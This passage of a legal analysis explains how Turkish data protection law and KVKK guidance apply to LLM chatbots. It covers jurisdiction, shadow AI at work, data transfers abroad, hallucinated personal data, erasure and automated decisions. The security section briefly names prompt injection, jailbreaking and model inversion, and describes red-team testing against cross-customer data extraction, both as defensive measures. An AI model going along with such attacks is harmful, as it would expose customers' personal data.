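Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its main or only EU establishment in one country deals with that country's authority on cross-border processing. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, after the Garante had opened its case. The Garante passed continuing infringements to Ireland but argued that it could still punish those OpenAI had completed before that date. The court held, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion, that the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not made a final decision by 15 February.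 It added that the Garante's distinction would force a court to examine the infringements before it could tell which authority was competent.

The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's notices were adequate. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the result a procedural defeat for the Garante that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is fair about the fine, but the Garante's criticisms are still a useful list of what an authority may look for. OpenAI's successful defence would not work in Turkey, because Turkey is outside the one-stop-shop system and the Board does not have to hand a case to Ireland.

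### The chatbot note and the advice to users

The KVKK's 2024 chatbot note covers more than LLMs. Mondaq's summary of it mentions Alexa and Siri alongside ChatGPT and Gemini. The summary also lists the data that chatbots may process besides the conversation itself: account and payment details, uploaded files, IP addresses, session times, cookies, and information from linked social media accounts.

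Under the note, developers should assess the risks before they process any personal data. While they build the chatbot, they should protect privacy by design and by default, so that the most protective settings apply unless the user changes them, and secure the transmission of text, voice and other media. Once the chatbot is in service, they must inform users, protect the data with measures such as encryption, obtain explicit consent where the Law requires it, and keep the software up to date. If children may use the chatbot, its provider needs a way to check age. Moroğlu Arseven's *Information Note on Chatbots (e.g., ChatGPT) Released* adds that the KVKK refers to international standards and certification, and wants the legal basis explained.

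The KVKK also worries about users who reveal more than they need to. In February 2025 it advised them to phrase prompts in anonymous and general terms, read the system's policies on collecting and storing data, and avoid sharing information about their health, finances or legal affairs, according to EY. The advice is sensible, but someone asking a chatbot about a rash or a divorce can hardly follow it and still get a useful answer.

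Advising users what not to enter does not relieve the provider of its duties. The EDPB's taskforce wrote that a provider may not shift its risks to users, for instance with a term that makes them responsible for what they type. The retailer's request that customers not enter health details is still worth including, but the retailer must handle those details lawfully if a customer enters them anyway.

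### Staff use and "shadow AI"

The KVKK's workplace document, *İş Yerlerinde Üretken Yapay Zekâ Araçlarının Kullanımı*, covers generative AI tools that third parties offer to the public, such as chatbots, coding assistants and translation tools. It mainly addresses "shadow AI", which it defines as employees' use of such tools in their work without the organisation's knowledge, approval or control.

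The term "shadow AI" comes from "shadow IT", an older term for unapproved technology at work, such as a personal cloud account in which an employee stores company files. The KVKK considers shadow AI a different kind of problem because the tools also generate content and can influence decisions. Employees mostly mean no harm and use the tools to save time and do better work. The tools are cheap and easy to use, and the employer often has no clear policy. Employees may paste in meeting notes, internal correspondence, draft reports, and information about colleagues or customers.

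The KVKK lists six risks:

- **Accountability:** the organisation cannot later establish which data an employee used or why the tool gave a particular result, which makes it hard to investigate an incident or prove compliance.
- **Decisions:** staff may act on wrong, inconsistent or biased outputs that nobody has checked.
- **Trade secrets and intellectual property:** source code, designs or business strategies may end up in the provider's training data or reach unauthorised people.
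- **Reputation:** customers and partners lose trust in an organisation that publishes errors.
- **Security:** personal devices and unmanaged connections to other software give attackers more ways in.
- **Personal data:** employees may process data unlawfully, and details from a prompt may resurface in an answer to somebody else.

The KVKK nevertheless advises against a complete ban, because it thinks employees would keep using the tools where the employer cannot see them. It offers no figures for this, but the reasoning is plausible, since anyone with a phone can get around a block on an office computer.

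The KVKK recommends a written policy on staff use of generative AI that employees can easily find. The policy should name the permitted tools and set out the tasks, purposes and conditions of use. It should also cover the information staff may enter, the use of outputs, confidentiality and security, risk handling, and training. The KVKK also suggests that employers announce changes promptly and give staff a way to report problems.

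There is no single approach to governing staff use that suits all organisations. The KVKK describes how some allow staff to use generative AI to develop ideas, improve the language of a text and summarise online information on a subject, provided the prompt contains no personal data, trade secrets or sensitive company information. Some policies prohibit sharing customer files, human resources data and internal correspondence. The KVKK presents these as examples, not its own rules. Australia's regulator gives firmer advice. The KVKK (2024) reported in its bulletin that the regulator advises organisations, as good practice, not to enter personal information into publicly available generative AI tools.

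When employees describe a real situation in a prompt, the KVKK recommends general wording without names, dates or places. This reduces the risk but does not always make the prompt anonymous. For example, an employee might ask for help with a warning letter to "a branch manager who has missed three weeks of work". If only one manager has been absent that long, colleagues will know who it is.

The KVKK also suggests technical controls. Employers can limit staff to approved tools, restrict access to outside platforms at network level, allow access only from company devices, and grant access by role and need. A retailer might let its marketing team use a chatbot for slogans, give customer service staff only a tool whose supplier has signed a suitable contract, and keep its payroll team off public tools. These controls amount to a ban on every tool the employer has not approved, so they will reduce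 shadow AI only if the approved tools are good enough.

An employer that logs prompts to enforce its policy processes its employees' data and must inform them too. It should also check the Board's decision 2026/2035 of 16 September 2026 on monitoring the communication channels that employers provide for work.

Shadow AI can also make the company's other documents inaccurate. If a customer service employee pastes a complaint into a personal ChatGPT account, the customer's data go to a recipient that the company's privacy notice does not mention, and probably leave Turkey without a valid transfer arrangement.

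### Sending data abroad

Most commercial LLMs run on servers outside Turkey. When the retailer's chatbot passes a question to one of them, any personal data in it go abroad, and the retailer must comply with Article 9 of the Law as well as have a legal basis. Article 9 offers three routes:

1. **An adequacy decision.** The Board can declare that a country, a sector within it or an international organisation protects data adequately.
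2. **Appropriate safeguards.** These are a standard contract, binding corporate rules that the Board has approved for a group of companies, a written undertaking that the Board has authorised, or an agreement between public bodies, also with the Board's permission. People must also be able to exercise their rights and obtain effective legal remedies in the destination country.
3. **Exceptions for occasional transfers.** These include explicit consent after a warning about the risks, and transfers necessary for a contract with the person.

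The first route, an adequacy decision, has been unavailable in practice. The Board had recognised no country by early 2025, and the law firm Erdem & Erdem reported no adequacy decisions from then until the end of October 2026. The exceptions do not suit a chatbot that regularly sends data abroad. Companies could base regular transfers on explicit consent only until 1 September 2024, so chatbot notices that still do so are out of date.

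That leaves most companies with the standard contract. The KVKK has published four versions, and the right one depends on whether the sender and the recipient are controllers or processors. The retailer needs the controller-to-processor version if its supplier only generates answers, and the controller-to-controller version for any messages the supplier uses to train its own models. The parties may not change the text, but they fill in annexes that describe the transfer. The KVKK's January 2025 guide explains how to complete the annexes, according to EY.

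The sender or recipient must notify the KVKK within five working days of signing. The KVKK opened an online module for these notifications in October 2024, according to its bulletin. Missing the deadline carries a separate fine of roughly 90,000 to 1.8 million lira in 2026, which the Board can impose on processors as well as controllers.

A company in Istanbul has more to do at this step than one in Paris. The French company can use a server in Dublin or Frankfurt without any transfer arrangement, because data move freely within the EU, whereas for the Turkish company using either server means sending data abroad. The European Commission has also recognised the data protection of a number of other countries as adequate, and in 2023 it extended this to American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. When a French company needs standard clauses, it does not have to notify its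 data protection authority that it is using them.

The Turkish company also depends on its supplier's cooperation. A large provider that sells on the same terms worldwide may be reluctant to sign a separate Turkish contract, and a small retailer has little power to insist. The retailer can instead remove personal data from messages before they leave its systems, which works for questions about sizes but not always for questions about a particular order. It can also run a downloadable model on servers in Turkey, which avoids the transfer but makes the retailer responsible for maintaining and securing it.

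## Personal data in model outputs and the rights of the people concerned

An LLM can produce personal data that nobody typed into it, so a company that keeps every name out of its customers' prompts still has duties under the Law over its chatbot's answers.

### Three ways personal data reach an answer

A model may reproduce true information from its training data. If someone's email address appears on many pages in the training set, the model may learn to repeat it exactly. Güçlütürk's *Generative AI and Data Subject Rights Under Turkish Data Protection Law* recommends removing duplicates before training to reduce this risk. Correcting the data would not help, because the address is already right and the person objects to the chatbot giving it out at all.

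Information from one user's prompts can also leak to other users, either because the provider trained a later model on users' conversations or because of a software fault. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. If outsiders obtain personal data unlawfully, Article 12 of the Law requires the controller to notify the people affected and the Board as soon as possible. The Board expects to be notified within 72 hours.

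Finally, the model may invent something about a real person, an error known as a hallucination. According to KST Law, the KVKK explains that these systems choose statistically likely words without understanding them, so an answer can be fluent and entirely fictitious. A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data. The Law covers "any information" about a person, and the right it gives people to have inaccurate data corrected would make little sense if only true information counted.

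One answer can combine true and false information. In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons. The murders never happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his children.

### Keeping outputs accurate

Gen Temizer reports that, under the accuracy principle in Article 4, the KVKK advises monitoring and filtering outputs that contain personal data. According to Erdem & Erdem's *Kişisel Verilerin Korunması Bülteni* (2026), the workplace document also calls for continued human oversight of AI outputs.

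The clothing retailer from the earlier examples can have its chatbot copy delivery dates from the order database, which makes invented dates less likely. Its employees cannot read every reply about a parcel, but they can review statements that could harm someone, such as an accusation of fraud. The warning in the chat window that answers can be wrong is useful but probably not enough. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce took that view of similar warnings under the GDPR, whose accuracy principle is almost identical to the Turkish one.

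The EDPS gives more detailed advice on accuracy in its October 2025 orientations for EU institutions. An institution that buys a system should obtain contractual assurances and documentation on how the supplier kept its data accurate. It may use the supplier's accuracy statistics as an indicator, but it must also monitor the outputs itself. In one example, an institution uses generative AI to summarise job applicants' CVs, and an employee checks every summary against what the applicant submitted.

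The EDPS also tells institutions to reconsider using a system if they cannot maintain accuracy. The summaries of the 2025 Guide contain no such general advice, but they report that the KVKK recommends caution when an organisation plans to use generative AI in decisions about people and cannot foresee or manage the risks.

### Security measures

Moroğlu Arseven writes that, under the security duty in Article 12, the KVKK expects those who use generative AI to go beyond conventional information security, including by keeping logs that let them trace what a system did. The KVKK wants controllers to guard against attacks such as model inversion, membership inference, prompt injection, jailbreaking and reverse engineering of the model.

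Hergüner Bilgen Üçer report that the KVKK recommends privacy by design and by default. The retailer's most valuable precaution may be to give the chatbot access only to the logged-in customer's order record. An attacker who manipulates the chatbot then cannot use it to extract other customers' records.

An impact assessment should come before launch and cover each stage of the system's life. Testers then use red teaming to check whether the precautions work, for instance by trying to get one customer's address while logged in as another. Gürkaynak and colleagues add that safeguards should prevent the model from memorising and reproducing personal data.

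The KVKK also recommends privacy-enhancing technologies. One that Güçlütürk discusses is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's records. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, including a person's records can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, but it requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. The guarantee is also harder to apply to web text, where information about one person may be spread across hundreds of documents by different authors.

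### A request under Article 11

Suppose Elif, a customer, asks the retailer's chatbot why her refund is late. It replies that the retailer has flagged her account for repeatedly returning worn clothes. Both claims are false. The system then saves a summary of the conversation, including the accusation, in her customer profile.

Article 11 gives her the right to learn whether and why the retailer processes her data and who receives them, to have wrong data corrected, and to have data erased under the conditions in Article 7. She can also require the retailer to pass the correction or erasure on to anyone who received the data. *Personal Data Protection Law* (2016), an English translation of the Law with its 2024 amendments, sets out the procedure in Articles 13 to 15:

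1. Elif sends her request to the retailer, in writing or by another method the Board accepts. The retailer is the controller for the conversation, so it cannot simply refer her to the LLM's supplier.
2. The retailer finds her data. It has to search the transcripts, her profile, any dataset it has prepared for fine-tuning, and what the supplier stores on its behalf. Hergüner Bilgen Üçer report that the KVKK urges controllers to keep records through data mapping or labelling so that they can do this.
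3. The retailer replies as soon as possible and within 30 days at most. It must either do what she asks or give reasons for refusing. The reply is normally free.
4. If the retailer refuses, answers inadequately or does not answer, Elif can complain to the Board. She cannot do so before she has asked the retailer.
5. The Board can demand documents, which the retailer must send within 15 days. If the Board finds an infringement, the retailer must remedy it without delay and within 30 days of notification at most. If the Board does not answer Elif within 60 days of her complaint, the Law treats the complaint as rejected.

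*The rights of data subjects* (Köksal, 2021) explains how the Board calculates the time limit for complaints. If Elif sends her request on 1 March and the retailer replies on 20 March, she has 30 days from the reply, until 19 April. If it has not replied by 31 March, she can complain immediately and has until 30 April, 60 days after her request. A late reply on 10 April does not extend that deadline.

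The GDPR gives a controller one month to answer a request, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests, and lets people complain to the authority without first approaching the company. The Law gives the retailer no extension, and it gives Elif no right to have her data moved to another company (data portability).

People need to see their data to use their right to correct them, but Article 11 does not expressly mention access. Güçlütürk reports that the Board held in decision 2020/13 that the right to request information includes access to the data. The case concerned recorded telephone calls, and the Board allowed the company to provide transcripts instead of access to its recording system. Güçlütürk argues by analogy that people should receive a meaningful summary of how an LLM used their data, but not access to the model. Elif could therefore expect a copy of the conversation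 and the note in her profile.

If she suffered damage, for example because the retailer withheld her refund, she can also claim compensation in court. The KVKK is active in enforcement generally. Gün + Partners (2026) reports that the KVKK fined 876 controllers a total of 352.5 million lira in 2025, about 400,000 lira each, and that it opened inquiries on its own initiative into Google Assistant and Grok, xAI's chatbot.

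### Correcting the stored data, the filter and the model

The retailer's stored data is the easiest to correct. The retailer should delete the accusation from Elif's profile and from any dataset meant for fine-tuning. If the chatbot consults the profile before answering, the deletion also stops it from repeating the accusation from that source. The transcript is harder to deal with because it accurately records a false statement. Elif may want it erased, but either side may need it as evidence. The retailer could mark the passage as false, restrict who can read it and delete it once the dispute is over. It can refuse to erase her invoices for as long as tax law requires it to keep them.

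An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it. Güçlütürk considers filters a practical response to erasure requests, but accepts that the model may still generate the data internally. A filter that blocks only replies linking Elif to fraud would leave the chatbot useful to her. Blocking her whole name would stop it from answering questions about her orders, and would affect other customers with the same name. ChatGPT had this problem in late 2024, when it would not write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A filter also has to store some of the information it suppresses, so it processes personal data itself.

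The model is the hardest part to correct. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters, and usually no single parameter holds a fact that an engineer could delete. Retraining from scratch without a person's data would remove the data's influence, but it can cost many millions of dollars. Researchers have methods for removing particular information from a trained model, but it is difficult to prove that the information is gone, and testers have sometimes recovered it. Even retraining might not help Elif, because the accusation was probably never in the training data, and a model trained on less data about a person can still invent things about them.

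Güçlütürk concludes that erasure should cover identifiable data in training sets but generally not the model, because one person's data have a negligible effect on a large model and retraining it would be disproportionate. He allows exceptions where a model is designed to produce highly personalised outputs that pose a clear risk or, in extreme cases, keeps leaking personal data. His paper predates the 2025 Guide and belongs to a series that Galatasaray University organised with Meta, which develops LLMs. His argument about retraining is convincing for a general-purpose model but much weaker for a small model that the retailer has fine-tuned on 20,000 customer emails, because the retailer could remove Elif's emails and repeat the fine-tuning cheaply.

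The KVKK acknowledges the practical difficulties. According to Gen Temizer, it still maintains that people's rights apply to training data, fine-tuning, outputs and users' queries. The summaries do not say whether a controller must ever retrain a model or whether a filter is enough.

European authorities have faced the same question in complaints about ChatGPT. In April 2024 the Austrian organisation noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking other information about the person too. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart, which was still handling it in March 2025. That month noyb filed Holmen's complaint in Norway, asking the authority there to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. By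 then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

That argument assumes that a model can contain personal data before anyone asks it a question. The Hamburg data protection authority rejected this assumption in a July 2024 discussion paper. An LLM splits text into fragments called tokens and learns numerical relationships between them. In the authority's view, the parameters hold no information about a particular person, so storing an LLM does not count as processing personal data. People can therefore exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. The authority also concluded that unlawful training does not in itself make later use of the model unlawful.

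Some models reproduce passages of their training data word for word. If someone can recover a phone number from a model's parameters, it seems artificial to say that the parameters do not contain it. The Hamburg authority answered this objection by saying that a matching output does not prove that the model stored the data as such, and that extraction may take disproportionate effort.

Five months later, the EDPB chose a case-by-case test in Opinion 28/2024. As the EDPS summarises it, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person concerned, the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain them through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that readily outputs one private person's phone number would fail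 the test, even if it revealed nothing about anyone else.

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with evidence. The EDPB looks at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks in testing. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data cannot count as anonymous.

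Güçlütürk's view is closer to Hamburg's. He argues that processing occurs only when the model produces identifiable information, because otherwise every generative model would process personal data continuously and the obligations would be unmanageable. But on this view, if a hospital fine-tuned a model on patient records and sent the file to another company, the Law would not apply to the transfer, even if the recipient could extract the patients' diagnoses.

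The summaries of the 2025 Guide do not report a Turkish position on this dispute. Gen Temizer and KST Law both say that personal data in a training set may influence the model's internal structure, which is a weaker claim than saying the model contains that data. The Law defines anonymised data more strictly than the GDPR does, so the result in Turkey could be stricter than under the EDPB's test. A developer in Turkey should therefore keep at least the evidence that the EDPB would ask for.

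### Objecting to automated decisions

Article 11(1)(g) gives people the right to object to an unfavourable result that comes from analysing their data solely through automated systems. Article 22 of the GDPR goes further by restricting such decisions in advance, but only where they have legal or similarly significant effects. The Turkish right applies only after the decision, but the Law sets no threshold for how serious the result must be.

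Elif can object if the retailer's chatbot refuses her refund because a program has scored her as a likely fraudster and no employee was involved. Güçlütürk wrote in late 2024 that neither the Law nor the Board's decisions explained what should happen next, and suggested a fresh assessment by a person. The 2025 Guide moves towards this, since according to Gen Temizer, the KVKK sees the right to object as a way to request a reassessment of both the decision and the grounds for it. Moroğlu Arseven adds that such systems must be explainable, auditable and open to human intervention. The retailer should therefore record the reasons for each refusal and let the reviewing employee overturn it.

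A company that has an employee approve every automated refusal is unlikely to avoid the right if the employee confirms 300 an hour. Güçlütürk writes that only meaningful human intervention takes a decision outside the provision. The EDPS tells institutions to consider how much weight the system's output has in the final decision, and to guard against employees relying on it too readily. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

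### Systems that act by themselves

Someone may notice a chatbot's false statement before it does harm, but an AI agent can act on the same error before anyone has read it, for example by cancelling an order and closing the customer's account. Mondaq's *Quick Read Technology Law Updates in Türkiye March 2026* (2026) reports that the KVKK, in its document of 12 March 2026, links the risks of agentic systems to their autonomy, their several layers and how they change over time.

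*Personal Data Protection Authority Publishes the Document Titled "Agentic AI"* (Mutlu, 2026) describes the Authority's document as a general assessment of data protection over the life of agentic AI systems. These systems make existing duties harder to meet. If one agent reads Elif's messages, another scores her account and a third closes it, the retailer needs logs from all three to explain the result. An agent that finds a new source of data during a task may also process personal data beyond the purposes in the privacy notice.

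The Spanish authority, the AEPD, published its own guide to agentic AI in February 2026. It gives controllers more practical advice, including on limiting what an agent remembers and which data and services it can reach. The EDPS considers it especially important to preserve the right to human intervention when an institution uses autonomous agents. The retailer could let its agent grant refunds on its own but require an employee to examine the case before a refund is refused, since Article 11(1)(g) applies only to results that go against the customer.
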